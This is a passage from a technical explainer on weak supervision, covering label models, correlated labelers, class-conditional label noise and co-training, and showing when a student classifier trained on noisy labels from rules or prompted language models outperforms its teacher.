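Averaging the votes without weights would give a probability of 67% for all three kinds of split. Training a student on the hard majority labels would give every label equal weight, even though nearly half of those in the bottom row are wrong.

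Small changes in accuracy can make the weights matter. If prompt C were right on 65% of reviews instead of 70%, B and C together could no longer outvote A, so the best weighted vote would always match A's label. It would be 90% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the majority vote. In this case, the owner would use the label model to learn which prompt to trust.

Ratner and colleagues found that how much weighting helps depends partly on the average number of votes per example. It should help most when this number is moderate, because conflicts are rare with very few votes, and with very many the majority is almost always right already, as long as the average labeling function is better than chance. In five of their applications, with averages of 1.2 to 2.3 votes per example, the label model's labels were between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote. Some of this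 gain comes from breaking ties, because their measure counts a tied vote as a mistake by the majority.

### When labelers make the same mistakes

All of this depends on the labelers making errors independently, which three prompts to the same language model probably won't do. If the model mislabels a sarcastic review under one wording, it may well mislabel it under the others.

Consider an extreme case. Prompt A is right on 90% of reviews and prompt C on 70%, and the owner accidentally enters C twice. A's agreement with each copy gives E = 0.32, and the copies always agree with each other, so for them E = 1. The formula gives

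- for A, √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, an estimated accuracy of 66%
- for each copy of C, √(0.32 × 1 / 0.32) = 1, an estimated accuracy of 100%

The label model treats the copies' agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives prompt A no weight. Its labels are 70% accurate, but it assigns each one a probability of 100%. A majority vote would also be 70% accurate, because the copies outvote prompt A whenever they disagree with it. Averaging the votes, however, would have marked the disputed labels as uncertain.

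Much milder overlap can also distort the estimated accuracies. In the earlier example, A, B and C have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If their errors are independent, B and C are both wrong on 6% of reviews. If they are both wrong on 11% instead, because some reviews are hard for both, the estimated accuracies become 80% for A, 91% for B and 77% for C, so the label model ranks B above A. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, since it would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

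Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten labeling functions. Five copy the same coin flip, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent fits the votes best when it assigns 100% accuracy to the coin-flip functions and 50% to the good ones.

*Data Programming* deals with this by letting people declare which functions depend on each other, for example that two are near-duplicates or that one is meant to fix the other's mistakes. For near-duplicates, the model has a term that makes the two likely to agree whatever the true label is, so their agreement no longer counts as strong evidence that they are right. On a task of finding disease names, declaring dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points.

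Users of early versions of Snorkel struggled to specify the dependencies by hand, partly because they kept changing their functions. Ratner and colleagues therefore added a step that searches the vote matrix for dependent pairs. With 100 functions and 10,000 examples, the search takes about 15 seconds, while fitting a model with every possible pair takes about 45 minutes. The model includes only dependencies stronger than a threshold, since including too many can cause overfitting. Snorkel sets this threshold automatically by counting the dependent pairs at a range of thresholds and picking the point beyond which their number rises sharply. One test pooled 125 functions that workshop participants had written to find married couples in news articles, many of them probably redundant. With the learned dependencies, the label model reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's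 functions alone.

FlyingSquid keeps the three-labeler formula but applies it only to groups whose members are independent, according to a list of dependencies that the user supplies or estimates. In the example with the prompt entered twice, no such group exists because there are really only two labelers, which are too few to estimate their accuracies. The owner would have to add another independent prompt. If it were right on 80% of reviews, it would form the same trio with A and C as in the original example, and the formula would work again.

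### What the theory promises about the student

*Data Programming* proves that, under certain conditions, the loss of a student trained on a label model's labels approaches the lowest loss that any student of the same kind could reach. It does so at the same rate as in training on clean labels. In both cases, halving the gap takes roughly four times as many examples, but with a label model the examples don't need human labels.

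The theorem is useful for this rate, not for its actual numbers. Its simplified version requires at least 2,000 labeling functions and

(356/ε²) · log(m/(3ε))

unlabeled examples, where m is the number of functions and ε is the target error. With 2,000 functions and ε = 0.1, that is about 313,000 examples. A fuller version covers any number of functions.

Three conditions must hold. The votes must follow the generative model, the training method must generalize, and the true label must be independent of the features the student uses, given all the votes on an example. The third condition means that once you know how every function voted on a review, you learn nothing more about whether it is positive by reading it.

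Lang and colleagues object that if this condition held, there would be nothing to gain from training a classifier. On the reviews where B and C outvote A, the majority labels are right 50.9% of the time. A student can improve on those labels only if something in the text separates the right ones from the wrong ones, and the condition rules that out. It also rules out coverage expansion, because the text would carry no information about the class on reviews where every function abstains. Under this condition, a student could still beat a badly weighted vote, but it could not beat a correct label model.

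The condition is easier to accept when the labeling functions use better evidence than the student will have. In one of Ratner and colleagues' applications, the functions read radiologists' written reports, while the student saw only the X-ray images. It's at least plausible that an image adds little to the information in its report. The student scored an AUC (the percentage chance of ranking a random abnormal image above a random normal one) of 72.0, compared with 76.2 for a student trained on human labels.

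Snorkel's own results contradict the condition, though, when the labeling functions and the student read the same text. For example, one sentence from a medical abstract describes a patient who showed signs of myasthenia gravis after receiving magnesium. All 33 labeling functions abstained on it, but the student correctly classified it as a chemical causing a disease. The table gives F1 scores for Snorkel's four text tasks.

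| Task | Label model alone | Student, unweighted votes | Student, label model's probabilities | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 33.8 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in patient records | 74.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing disease | 38.5 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples | 57.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The student outperformed the label model on three of the four tasks, mainly because it found more of the true relations. On chemical reactions, its recall was 39.2%, compared with 21.6% for the label model. Many of these gains are probably coverage expansion, since the label model has no votes to combine when every labeling function abstains. On married couples, the label model even outperformed the student trained on human labels. These students were LSTMs, an older type of network, and a pretrained language model might have done better.

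Fu and colleagues have a theorem too, and it doesn't require the votes to follow the label model exactly. But Lang and colleagues show that it can't explain a student that outperforms its labels either. For the two keyword rules, with balanced classes and equal error rates and coverage in both, the theorem's upper limit on the student's error becomes

coverage × 4α(1 − α) + (1 − coverage)

where α now stands for the error rate of the rules. Recall the rules that covered 30% of reviews and were wrong on 15% of those. The formula guarantees only that the student's error is at most 85.3%, while the student in that example had an error of 18.5%. Even on the covered reviews alone, the limit is 51%, more than three times the error of the rules themselves.

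### Label models compared with majority vote

A label model may not do much better than a simple vote if it mostly changes probabilities and can be misled by correlated labelers. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 83 combinations of methods on 14 classification datasets. No method was best on every dataset, and each of the six label models, including majority vote, was part of the best combination on at least one.

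The table gives average scores, using accuracy for some datasets and F1 for others. MeTaL is a later label model from the group behind Snorkel. The students are BERT models trained on soft labels.

| Way of merging the votes | Merged votes alone (14 datasets) | BERT student (10 text datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 72.8 |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.4 | 71.8 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 | 70.3 |
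| Data programming | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 45.0 | 51.1 |

MeTaL produced the best labels on average, but the best BERT students learned from majority-vote labels. Lang and colleagues think results like these suggest that the merging method isn't what makes weak supervision work. The student's training method seems to matter more. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained BERT on hard majority-vote labels with COSINE, which also learns from examples no labeling function covers, the average score rose from 72.2 to 76.8.

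For five of the six merging methods, BERT's average score was 0.3 to 3.4 points higher with soft labels (probabilities) than with hard ones.

Whether a BERT student outperforms the MeTaL labels it was trained on depends on the dataset. The student scored higher on seven of the ten text datasets. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 88.3% on Yelp restaurant reviews and from 62.3% to 86.8% on AG News. On spam text messages, F1 rose from 7.1 to 90.4, probably because each labeling function votes on very few messages, while the student could classify all of them. But F1 fell from 46.6 to 17.2 on the dataset about married couples and from 69.6 to 56.7 on the one about chemicals causing disease.

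Zhang, Yu and colleagues also generated labeling functions automatically so that they could control the functions' properties. All the label models did about equally well when they picked the most accurate functions, but the results differed widely when they picked functions with strongly correlated errors, or functions that were much more accurate on some kinds of text than on others. In those cases, the newer label models did best. This suggests that the choice of label model matters most when the simple independence assumptions fail.

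Simple methods again did well in a more recent comparison, *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which tested majority vote, Dawid-Skene, Snorkel and FlyingSquid on harder tasks with more classes, less balanced classes or specialist text. The students trained on the pseudo-labels and then on some clean labels. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene did best. On a dataset of potentially unfair contract terms, where over 90% of the examples belong to one class, students with 200 clean labels reached an average F1 of 0.58 with majority vote and 0.57 with Dawid-Skene. They reached only 0.35 with FlyingSquid, no better than students trained without pseudo-labels. On voice commands, with about 2,000 clean labels, all four methods scored within a point of each other.

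Improving the labeling functions can also make the labels more accurate. For a task on interactions between chemicals and proteins, Zhang, Cai and colleagues changed the keywords in an existing set of functions and made seven of the functions account for the distance between the chemical and protein names. The accuracy of the merged labels rose from 55% to 63% on the examples they covered, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%.

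### Prompts as labeling functions

A language model can act as many labeling functions if each prompt contains a different question. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) tried this on three WRENCH datasets by turning the existing hand-written rules into yes-or-no questions. To find spam comments on YouTube, for example, they asked the model whether a comment tells the reader to do something. They counted "yes" as a vote for spam and "no" as an abstention, because plenty of spam doesn't tell the reader to do anything.

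They used FlyingSquid to merge the answers and trained a RoBERTa student on the result. For comparison, they trained the same kind of student on labels from one direct prompt, such as "Is the following comment spam?". The table shows the student's score with the single prompt and then with the merged answers. T0++ is an open model with 11 billion parameters, and the other three are smaller versions of GPT-3.

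| Labeler | YouTube spam (accuracy) | Text-message spam (F1) | Married couples (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0++ | 58.7 → 92.0 | 83.2 → 91.8 | 41.5 → 62.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 52.8 → 77.7 | 0.0 → 65.7 | 49.6 → 41.0 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 78.5 → 85.1 | 32.2 → 23.6 | 40.9 → 34.9 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 51.7 → 52.9 | 26.3 → 28.3 | 19.1 → 17.7 |

With T0++, the merged prompts helped on all three datasets. Students trained on the original hand-written rules scored 94.9, 92.4 and 37.9, so the prompts nearly matched the rules on spam and did far better on married couples.

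These comparisons are between two students, so they don't show whether either student outperformed its teacher. Smith and colleagues also tested the direct prompt without a student. T0++ scored 55.6% on YouTube spam this way, so the student trained on merged prompts was a large improvement. On married couples, the direct prompt scored 63.0, and the student trained on merged prompts only matched it. The jump from 41.5 to 62.9 is large mainly because the student trained on the single prompt did so badly, with results that varied widely between training runs.

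Text-message spam is the clearest case of a student outperforming its teacher without a label model. Prompting T0++ directly gave an F1 of 34.0, and the student trained on the resulting labels reached 83.2.

The gains from merging also come partly from human knowledge about spam that the single prompt lacked, because the 73 questions about text messages were translations of 73 rules that people had already written.

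The smaller models got worse in four of their nine comparisons. Smith and colleagues had applied contextual calibration to every prompt, and for Babbage and Ada this made many prompts vote on nearly every example, partly because some gave the same answer every time. The student trained on Babbage's labels labeled every text message as spam, which gives an F1 of 23.6. Babbage's answers to different prompts were also strongly correlated, while T0++'s answers varied more across prompts and repeated the same mistakes less. The independence assumption would predict this result, because merging works best when the labelers have different weaknesses.

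Asking many questions about every example is expensive. Running 73 prompts on 4,571 text messages took 333,683 queries. With the largest GPT-3 model, this would have cost about $729 at 2022 prices, compared with $8 for the single prompt, so Smith and colleagues left that model out.

A cheaper option is to have a language model write labeling functions as code, which can run on any number of examples almost for free. Zhang, Cai and colleagues list several papers from 2023 and 2024 that do this, including *The Alchemist*, whose title describes its labeling as 500 times cheaper than labeling with a language model. But code is more rigid than a prompt. Smith and colleagues compared code that searched for phrases like "check out" with a prompt that asked whether a comment contained those words. The code found only 45% of the spam but flagged nothing else. The prompt found 58% of the spam, and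 76% of what it flagged was spam. *DALL* (2026) combines data programming and large language models with active learning, in which people label the examples likely to be most useful.

A label model helps less when one of the labelers is a strong language model. Suppose one prompt to a current model labels 95% of reviews correctly, and two independent rules are each right on 80%. A majority vote is 94.4% accurate, slightly worse than the prompt alone, and the best weighted vote always follows the prompt. But the rules can still help identify which of the prompt's labels are more likely to be wrong. Both rules disagree with the prompt on 7% of reviews. The prompt is right on only 54% of those, and they contain nearly two thirds of its mistakes.

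## When label errors behave like random noise

Suppose the film website's teacher gave every review its correct label, then flipped some of the labels at random. Nothing in a review's text would help a student predict whether its label was flipped, so the only pattern the student could learn would be the true class. A student can outperform this kind of teacher by a wide margin, even if the teacher is wrong on a third of the reviews.

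### Errors that depend only on the true class

Call negative reviews class 0 and positive reviews class 1. The teacher has two error rates:

- r0 = P(pseudo-label 1 | true 0), the share of negative reviews it labels positive
- r1 = P(pseudo-label 0 | true 1), the share of positive reviews it labels negative

Label noise is class-conditional if, given the true class, the teacher's errors are independent of the student's input. The teacher may mislabel positive reviews more often than negative ones, but every positive review must have the same chance of a wrong label, whether it is long, short or sarcastic. The total noise is the sum of the two classes' error rates.

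A review can get pseudo-label 1 in two ways. It can be positive and keep its label, or be negative and get the wrong one. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(pseudo-label 1 | x) = (1 − r1) · P(true 1 | x) + r0 · (1 − P(true 1 | x))

= r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) · P(true 1 | x)

Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the same formula. The left-hand side is what a student learns if it trains with cross-entropy on enough pseudo-labels. This value is a linear function of the true probability, with slope 1 minus the total noise. If total noise is below 1, the line slopes upward, so the student ranks reviews correctly by how likely they are to be positive, even though its scores are wrong as probabilities.

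At a total noise of 1, the line is flat and the labels carry no information about the class. Above 1, the ranking reverses.

With balanced classes, total noise is below 1 whenever the teacher is more than 50% accurate. This doesn't always hold when classes are unbalanced. If 80% of the reviews are positive, a teacher that labels every review positive is 80% accurate, but it mislabels all the negative reviews (r0 = 1) and none of the positive ones (r1 = 0). Its total noise is therefore 1, and a student can learn nothing from its labels.

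With more than two classes, a teacher can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) note in *Label Noise* that if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, a student can ignore the noise and still learn the right classifier. For example, a teacher that is right on 20% of texts in a ten-class task gives each wrong class about 9% of the labels, so the true class is still the most common label.

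### Two teachers with the same accuracy

A student that ranks examples correctly can still misclassify them if its cutoff between the classes is wrong. The table compares two teachers that are each 65% accurate on balanced classes. It assumes that the text always makes the true class clear and that the student has plenty of data.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| r0 (negatives labeled positive) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
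| r1 (positives labeled negative) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Student's score for a negative review | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student's score for a positive review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Student's accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Best cutoff | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Teacher A's student classifies every review correctly, although more than a third of its training labels were wrong. Teacher B's student scores every review below 0.5, so it labels them all negative and is right half the time. Moving its cutoff to 0.25 raises its accuracy to 100% without retraining.

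*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) shows that the best cutoff is (1 + r0 − r1)/2, which equals 0.5 only when the error rates r0 and r1 are equal. When the text leaves some doubt about the class, even teacher A's student loses a little accuracy at 0.5. For this student, that cutoff corresponds to a true probability of two thirds, so it calls a review negative even if the review has a 60% chance of being positive.

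An owner who knows the error rates can also correct for them in other ways. Natarajan and colleagues change the training loss. For teacher B, one of their methods weights mistakes on pseudo-positive reviews three times as heavily as mistakes on pseudo-negative ones, because this teacher's positive labels are much more reliable. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods were over 88% accurate. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) leaves training unchanged and corrects the student's probabilities at test time.

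Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, describe a less obvious remedy, adding more noise. Changing a random third of teacher B's negative labels to positive lowers r1 from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises r0 from 0.1 to 0.4. Label accuracy drops from 65% to 60%, but the error rates are now equal, so the accuracy of a student with a cutoff of 0.5 rises from 50% to 100%.

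The owner usually doesn't know the error rates. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove that the owner can still find the cutoff that minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes. That cutoff is the share of pseudo-labels that are positive. Teacher B labels 25% of the reviews positive, so the cutoff is 0.25, the same as in the table. If the true classes are unbalanced, this cutoff generally doesn't maximize accuracy.

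Poyiadzi and colleagues propose a way to detect unequal error rates, using a few examples that an expert considers equally likely to belong to either class. The student should score these examples at about 0.5 if the error rates are equal. Teacher B's student would score them at 0.25, which is also the cutoff it needs. But their statistical test covers only logistic regression, and examples this ambiguous can be difficult to find.

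The choice of measure also matters when the owner compares students using held-out pseudo-labels. A perfect student matches 65% of teacher B's labels, while one that always answers "negative" matches 75%, so an owner who chose by plain agreement would pick the useless student. Balanced accuracy on the same pseudo-labels is 70% for the perfect student and 50% for the other. Menon and colleagues prove that under class-conditional noise, the student with the better balanced accuracy on pseudo-labels also has the better balanced accuracy on true labels, and that the same holds for AUC.

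### Why more noise requires more data

The examples so far assume unlimited data. With a limited number of reviews, the student has to distinguish the two classes by how often each one gets a positive label, and these frequencies differ by 1 minus the total noise.

Suppose some reviews are so alike that the student treats them as one, and the two error rates are equal. With a total noise of 0.7, 65% of these reviews' labels are right, and the majority of about 27 labels will be right 95% of the time. With a total noise of 0.98, only 51% are right, and it takes about 6,800 labels for the majority to be right as often.

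As a rule of thumb, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − total noise)². Total noise of 0.7 requires about 11 times as many examples as clean labels, 0.93 requires about 200 times as many, and 0.98 requires 2,500 times as many. The rule follows from the error bounds in van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, which multiply the usual error from limited data by roughly 1/(1 − total noise). That error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a doubled multiplier takes four times as many examples.

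A better training method can't avoid this added error in general. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from noisy labels, and in the worst case this limit grows with noise in the same way. They also show that training as if the labels were clean comes close to the limit. On a set of photographs with human labeling errors, they got the best published results at the time by fitting a plain linear classifier to a pretrained network's features.

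### A teacher that is right more than half the time

In *LLMAAA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues used a version of this reasoning to explain why students trained on ChatGPT's labels could outperform ChatGPT. For simplicity, they assume two classes, a teacher that labels each text correctly with the same probability p, which is above 0.5, and a student flexible enough to fit any function. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the student gives the correct class a probability of p on every text. Since p is above 0.5, the student always picks the correct class, even if the teacher is right only 51% of the time.

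The algebra is right, but it assumes p is the same for both classes. Teacher B is right 65% of the time, and its student, with the usual cutoff, 50% of the time.

The bigger problem is that a language model doesn't choose each label at random. At temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its output, it should give the same review the same label every time, so a student that fits its labels perfectly also repeats its mistakes.

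Zhang, Li and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that the teacher's answer to any one text is fixed, but its answers are still statistically random over the distribution of texts, so the same conclusion holds.

Label errors behave like random noise only if, given the true class, they are independent of everything in the text that the student can use. A 20% error rate over the whole collection doesn't establish this. Suppose two teachers each label 80% of reviews correctly. The first has a 20% chance of mislabeling any review, while the second mislabels every sarcastic review and no others. The first teacher's student can reach 100% accuracy, but the second teacher's student will stay at 80% if it learns to recognize sarcasm.

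The premise also conflicts with the assumption that the student can fit any function, because with unlimited data such a student would imitate a fixed teacher perfectly. A fixed teacher's mistakes look random only if the student can't separate the reviews the teacher gets wrong from similar ones it gets right. Otherwise, the errors follow a pattern in the input, and the formula for class-conditional noise no longer applies.

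In experiments with language-model teachers, the students fall well short of perfect. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried three teachers on finding names in Chinese text, each time training a student on 500 texts it had been unsure about. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Teacher | Teacher's F1 | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 74.9 |

GPT-3's student nearly doubled its teacher's score but still scored far below the other two students. It may have learned some of GPT-3's consistent errors, or 500 labels may have been too few at that level of noise. These scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

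*Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) examines which labels a student learns when it is trained to parse the grammatical structure of sentences. The teacher was Codex, a large OpenAI model, and the student was about 800 times smaller. The student matched the teacher's more accurate labels more closely than its less accurate ones, as expected if the errors were at least partly random. It outscored Codex by 2.7 F1 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. The errors were therefore harder to learn than the correct labels, but there is no sign that the student removed most of them.

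### Independence from two views of the same example

Blum and Mitchell found a setting in which the teacher and the student look at different information about the same example, so the teacher's errors could be independent of what the student sees even though the teacher follows a fixed rule.

Blum and Mitchell's example was classifying university web pages. Each page has two views, the words on it and the words in the links that point to it, and different people usually write the two. Blum and Mitchell assume that either view would be enough to classify a page, given enough labels, and that the two views are independent once the class is known. For example, if you already know that a page is a course home page, the words on it don't help you predict the words in the links.

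A crude rule based on the first view, the words on the page, can label examples for a student trained only on the second, the links. The rule makes the same mistakes every time, but they depend only on the words. Because the words are independent of the links given the class, the mistakes are class-conditional noise for the student.

Let p be the share of all pages that are course pages, c the share that the rule flags, and q the share of flagged pages that really are course pages. Then

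total noise = 1 − c · (q − p) / (p · (1 − p))

The total noise is below 1 whenever q is greater than p, so the rule only has to flag course pages more often than chance would. Suppose 20% of pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 5% of all pages, and 60% of the pages containing it are course pages. A rule that flags every page containing "handouts" misses 85% of the course pages and wrongly flags 2.5% of the others. These two error rates add up to a total noise of 0.875, so with enough unlabeled pages, the link student can still learn to classify pages correctly.

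The student can then label examples for a classifier on the first view, and the two can keep training each other, which is why the method is called co-training. Blum and Mitchell tested it on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labeled pages instead of a rule, and trained one classifier on page text and another on link text. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set.

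| | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Error after co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training more than halved the error of the page-text and combined classifiers. The link classifier improved much less, possibly because links contain too few words to identify the class well. If so, the links were not a sufficient view by themselves.

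Full independence is a very strong assumption, as Blum and Mitchell admit. If it held, unlabeled pages alone would nearly determine the correct classification. The two views would always agree only if the pages were divided correctly, divided correctly but with the class names swapped, or all put in one class. A slightly informative rule would then be enough to identify the correct division.

### Co-training a prompted model with a smaller one

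Film reviews don't come with a second view written by someone else. The prompted teacher and the student usually read the same text, so a confusing review may cause both to make errors. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) still tried co-training, using two models' internal representations of the text as the two views. They acknowledge that these views are highly dependent, and rely on later theory that requires only that the two models be different enough.

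In their zero-shot experiments, the first model was T0-3B, a smaller relative of T0++, and the second was DeBERTa-large. The algorithm works like this:

1. T0 labels all the unlabeled examples from a prompt, and the algorithm keeps the half with the most reliable labels. It judges reliability by the cut statistic, which favors examples whose labels match those of their neighbors.
2. DeBERTa trains on those labels, then labels all the examples itself. The algorithm again keeps the most reliable half.
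3. T0 trains on DeBERTa's labels.
4. The steps repeat for five rounds, and each round keeps another 10% of the examples.

Fine-tuning all of T0 would have taken a lot of compute, so Lang, Agrawal and colleagues trained only a "soft prompt", a block of 40,960 numbers placed in front of the input. Both models start afresh each round, and new labels replace the old ones, so the algorithm can correct earlier mistakes. The researchers decided when to stop training by using balanced accuracy on held-out pseudo-labels, the measure that Menon and colleagues' result supports, but they used 500 clean labels from another dataset to choose settings such as the number of rounds.

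The table shows test accuracy in percent on three tasks. RTE and CB are entailment tasks with two and three classes, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| | RTE | CB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, zero-shot | 68.9 | 58.9 | 56.4 |
| T0 after co-training | 87.0 | 67.9 | 49.1 |
| DeBERTa after co-training | 86.3 | 67.9 | 48.9 |
| T0 soft prompt, all true labels | 90.6 | 80.4 | 86.9 |
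| DeBERTa, all true labels | 93.3 | 95.2 | 86.1 |

On RTE, both models ended up about 18 points above the original teacher, and DeBERTa's PGR was 0.71. The selection step helped from the start because the half of T0's labels that the algorithm kept were 90% accurate.

For RTE and CB, the DeBERTa model had already trained on MNLI, a large human-labeled dataset for a very similar entailment task, before it trained on T0's labels. This weakens the result as evidence for learning without clean labels. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues don't report how well the model would have done on RTE without T0's labels.

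The teacher's labels must have mattered too, because the same DeBERTa model did much worse on RTE with a different teacher. In a second set of experiments, the teacher was GPT-3, which was given four labeled examples, one per prompt. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues could see only GPT-3's output probabilities, so instead of a soft prompt they trained a small model that calibrates and combines GPT-3's four answers. TREC is a task of sorting questions into six types.

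| | RTE | CB | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's combined answers | 62.8 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| The same after co-training | 64.9 | 83.5 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa after co-training | 67.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3's answers combined using all true labels | 67.8 | 82.7 | 91.9 |

DeBERTa outperformed GPT-3's combined answers on all three tasks, but it reached only 67.4% on RTE, probably because GPT-3's output probabilities contained too little information about the answer. Even when the combining model trained on all the true labels (bottom row), it was only 67.8% accurate on RTE. Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that each view is sufficient by itself, an assumption that GPT-3's probabilities probably did not meet. Repeated rounds also added little on RTE, since a DeBERTa model that trained just once on GPT-3 answers merged by Snorkel scored 67.2%.

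On TREC, the rounds produced both kinds of gain. Most question types showed coverage expansion, with the labels becoming slightly less accurate as the algorithm kept more of them. One type showed pseudolabel correction, because DeBERTa trained on labels that were 39% accurate in one round and then produced confident labels that were 58% accurate.

The method worked less well on CB than on RTE because CB has just 250 training examples. T0's total noise was only 0.21 at the start, and after one round of training, DeBERTa's most reliable labels were 98% accurate. But after the algorithm kept half of the examples and set some aside for validation, T0 had 112 left to train on, and its soft prompt overfit them. Its next labels were worse, DeBERTa trained on those, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions, so neither could improve the other. The final gain of nine points over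 zero-shot T0 amounts to five of the 56 test examples.

BoolQ had thousands of training examples, but the labels were too noisy. T0's starting accuracy of 56.4% sounds better than chance, yet 62% of the questions have the same answer, so always giving that answer would have scored higher. After its first round of training, DeBERTa's selected labels looked like this:

| Pseudo-label | Number of examples | Share that were right | Share expected by chance |
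|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 | 40% | 38% |
| 1 | 1,848 | 66% | 62% |

From these counts, r0 is about 0.32 and r1 about 0.62. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues put the total noise at 0.93, and at 0.98 for the labels T0 selected in the next round. Both figures are below 1, so in principle the labels still contained a usable signal. But by the rule of thumb above, these 5,118 labels were equivalent to about 25 clean ones at a total noise of 0.93, and the same number at 0.98 would be equivalent to about two. Since r1 was above 0.5, a student with the usual cutoff would also have had teacher B's problem. Changing the share of labels kept didn't help, and Lang, Agrawal and colleagues suggest starting from a better prompt or a larger version of T0.

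## When label errors follow a pattern in the input

A teacher's mistakes usually follow a pattern. A prompted model that takes one sarcastic review literally will probably take others literally too, and a keyword rule mislabels reviews that use its word in an unusual sense. The theory of class-conditional noise doesn't cover such errors, but a student can still outperform a teacher that makes them, depending on which reviews the student treats as similar.

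### Two teachers that are both 80% accurate

The two teachers from earlier each label 80% of reviews correctly. The random teacher mislabels a fifth of reviews at random, while the sarcasm-blind teacher labels every sarcastic review positive. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, including the sarcastic ones, which sound like praise and make up a fifth of all reviews.

Now imagine a student that sorts reviews into groups, sees no differences within a group, and gives each group its most common pseudo-label. With plenty of data, its accuracy depends on where it puts the sarcastic reviews:

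| The student groups sarcastic reviews | Random teacher | Sarcasm-blind teacher |
|---|---|---|
| with the other negative reviews | 100% | 100% |
| by themselves | 100% | 80% |
| with sincere praise | 80% | 80% |

In the top row, the teacher, which misses sarcasm, still labels a majority (60%) of the negative reviews correctly, so the student corrects every mistake. In the middle row, all the labels in the sarcastic group are wrong, and the student learns them. In the bottom row, the student recognizes only positive-sounding wording, so it couldn't learn to separate sarcasm from praise even from clean labels.

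The teacher's accuracy is 80% in all six cases, so the result can't be predicted from accuracy alone. Li and Cai prove a similar point for linear students and squared error. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student's features can express the largest part of the teachers' error in only one of the situations.

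Collecting more unlabeled text doesn't solve this problem. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs and teachers' labels, and therefore the same trained students, but different true labels. A student that outperforms its teacher in one case does worse than its teacher in the other. Without clean labels, any method for distinguishing the two cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

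Experiments also suggest that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) randomly changed 70% of the labels in AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, and BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. Within each topic, the correct label was still the most common, at 30% of articles, compared with about 23% for each wrong label. But on Hausa news labelled by rules, such as lists of African countries and capitals, only about half the labels were wrong and accuracy fell by up to 35%.

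The two datasets also differ in language and size (108,000 training texts versus 2,045), so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. But a second measurement also suggests that the type of error matters. Under random noise, BERT's loss on each training example separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC above 90. Under the rule-based noise, the AUC was much lower, which means BERT fit the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones.

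Students of current language models often stay close to their teachers. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained students to find names and other entities in four datasets. One student beat the language model that labeled its data, with an F1 of 84.4 against 83.5, and the other three trailed their teachers by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Students trained on clean labels scored 6 to 16 points above the language model, so the students trained on its labels had plenty of room to correct its errors but corrected very little.

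### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues developed their theory for teachers whose errors are fixed. They rely on a relationship between the mislabeled and correctly labeled texts rather than on randomness. Stating this relationship takes three definitions.

The neighborhood of a review x, written N(x), is the set of reviews that count as similar to it, such as its fluent paraphrases. The theory allows any definition of similarity, as long as x′ is a neighbor of x whenever x is a neighbor of x′.

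A student f is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbors the same label. A weaker version lets it slip occasionally. Let

r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ in N(x))

be the chance that a random neighbor gets a different label from x. The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) is at most η, and η = 0 gives the strict version.

Expansion describes how well neighborhoods connect one set of reviews, B, to another set, A. Take any part U of B that makes up more than a share q of it, and let N(U) be all the neighbors of reviews in U. The sets satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every such U,

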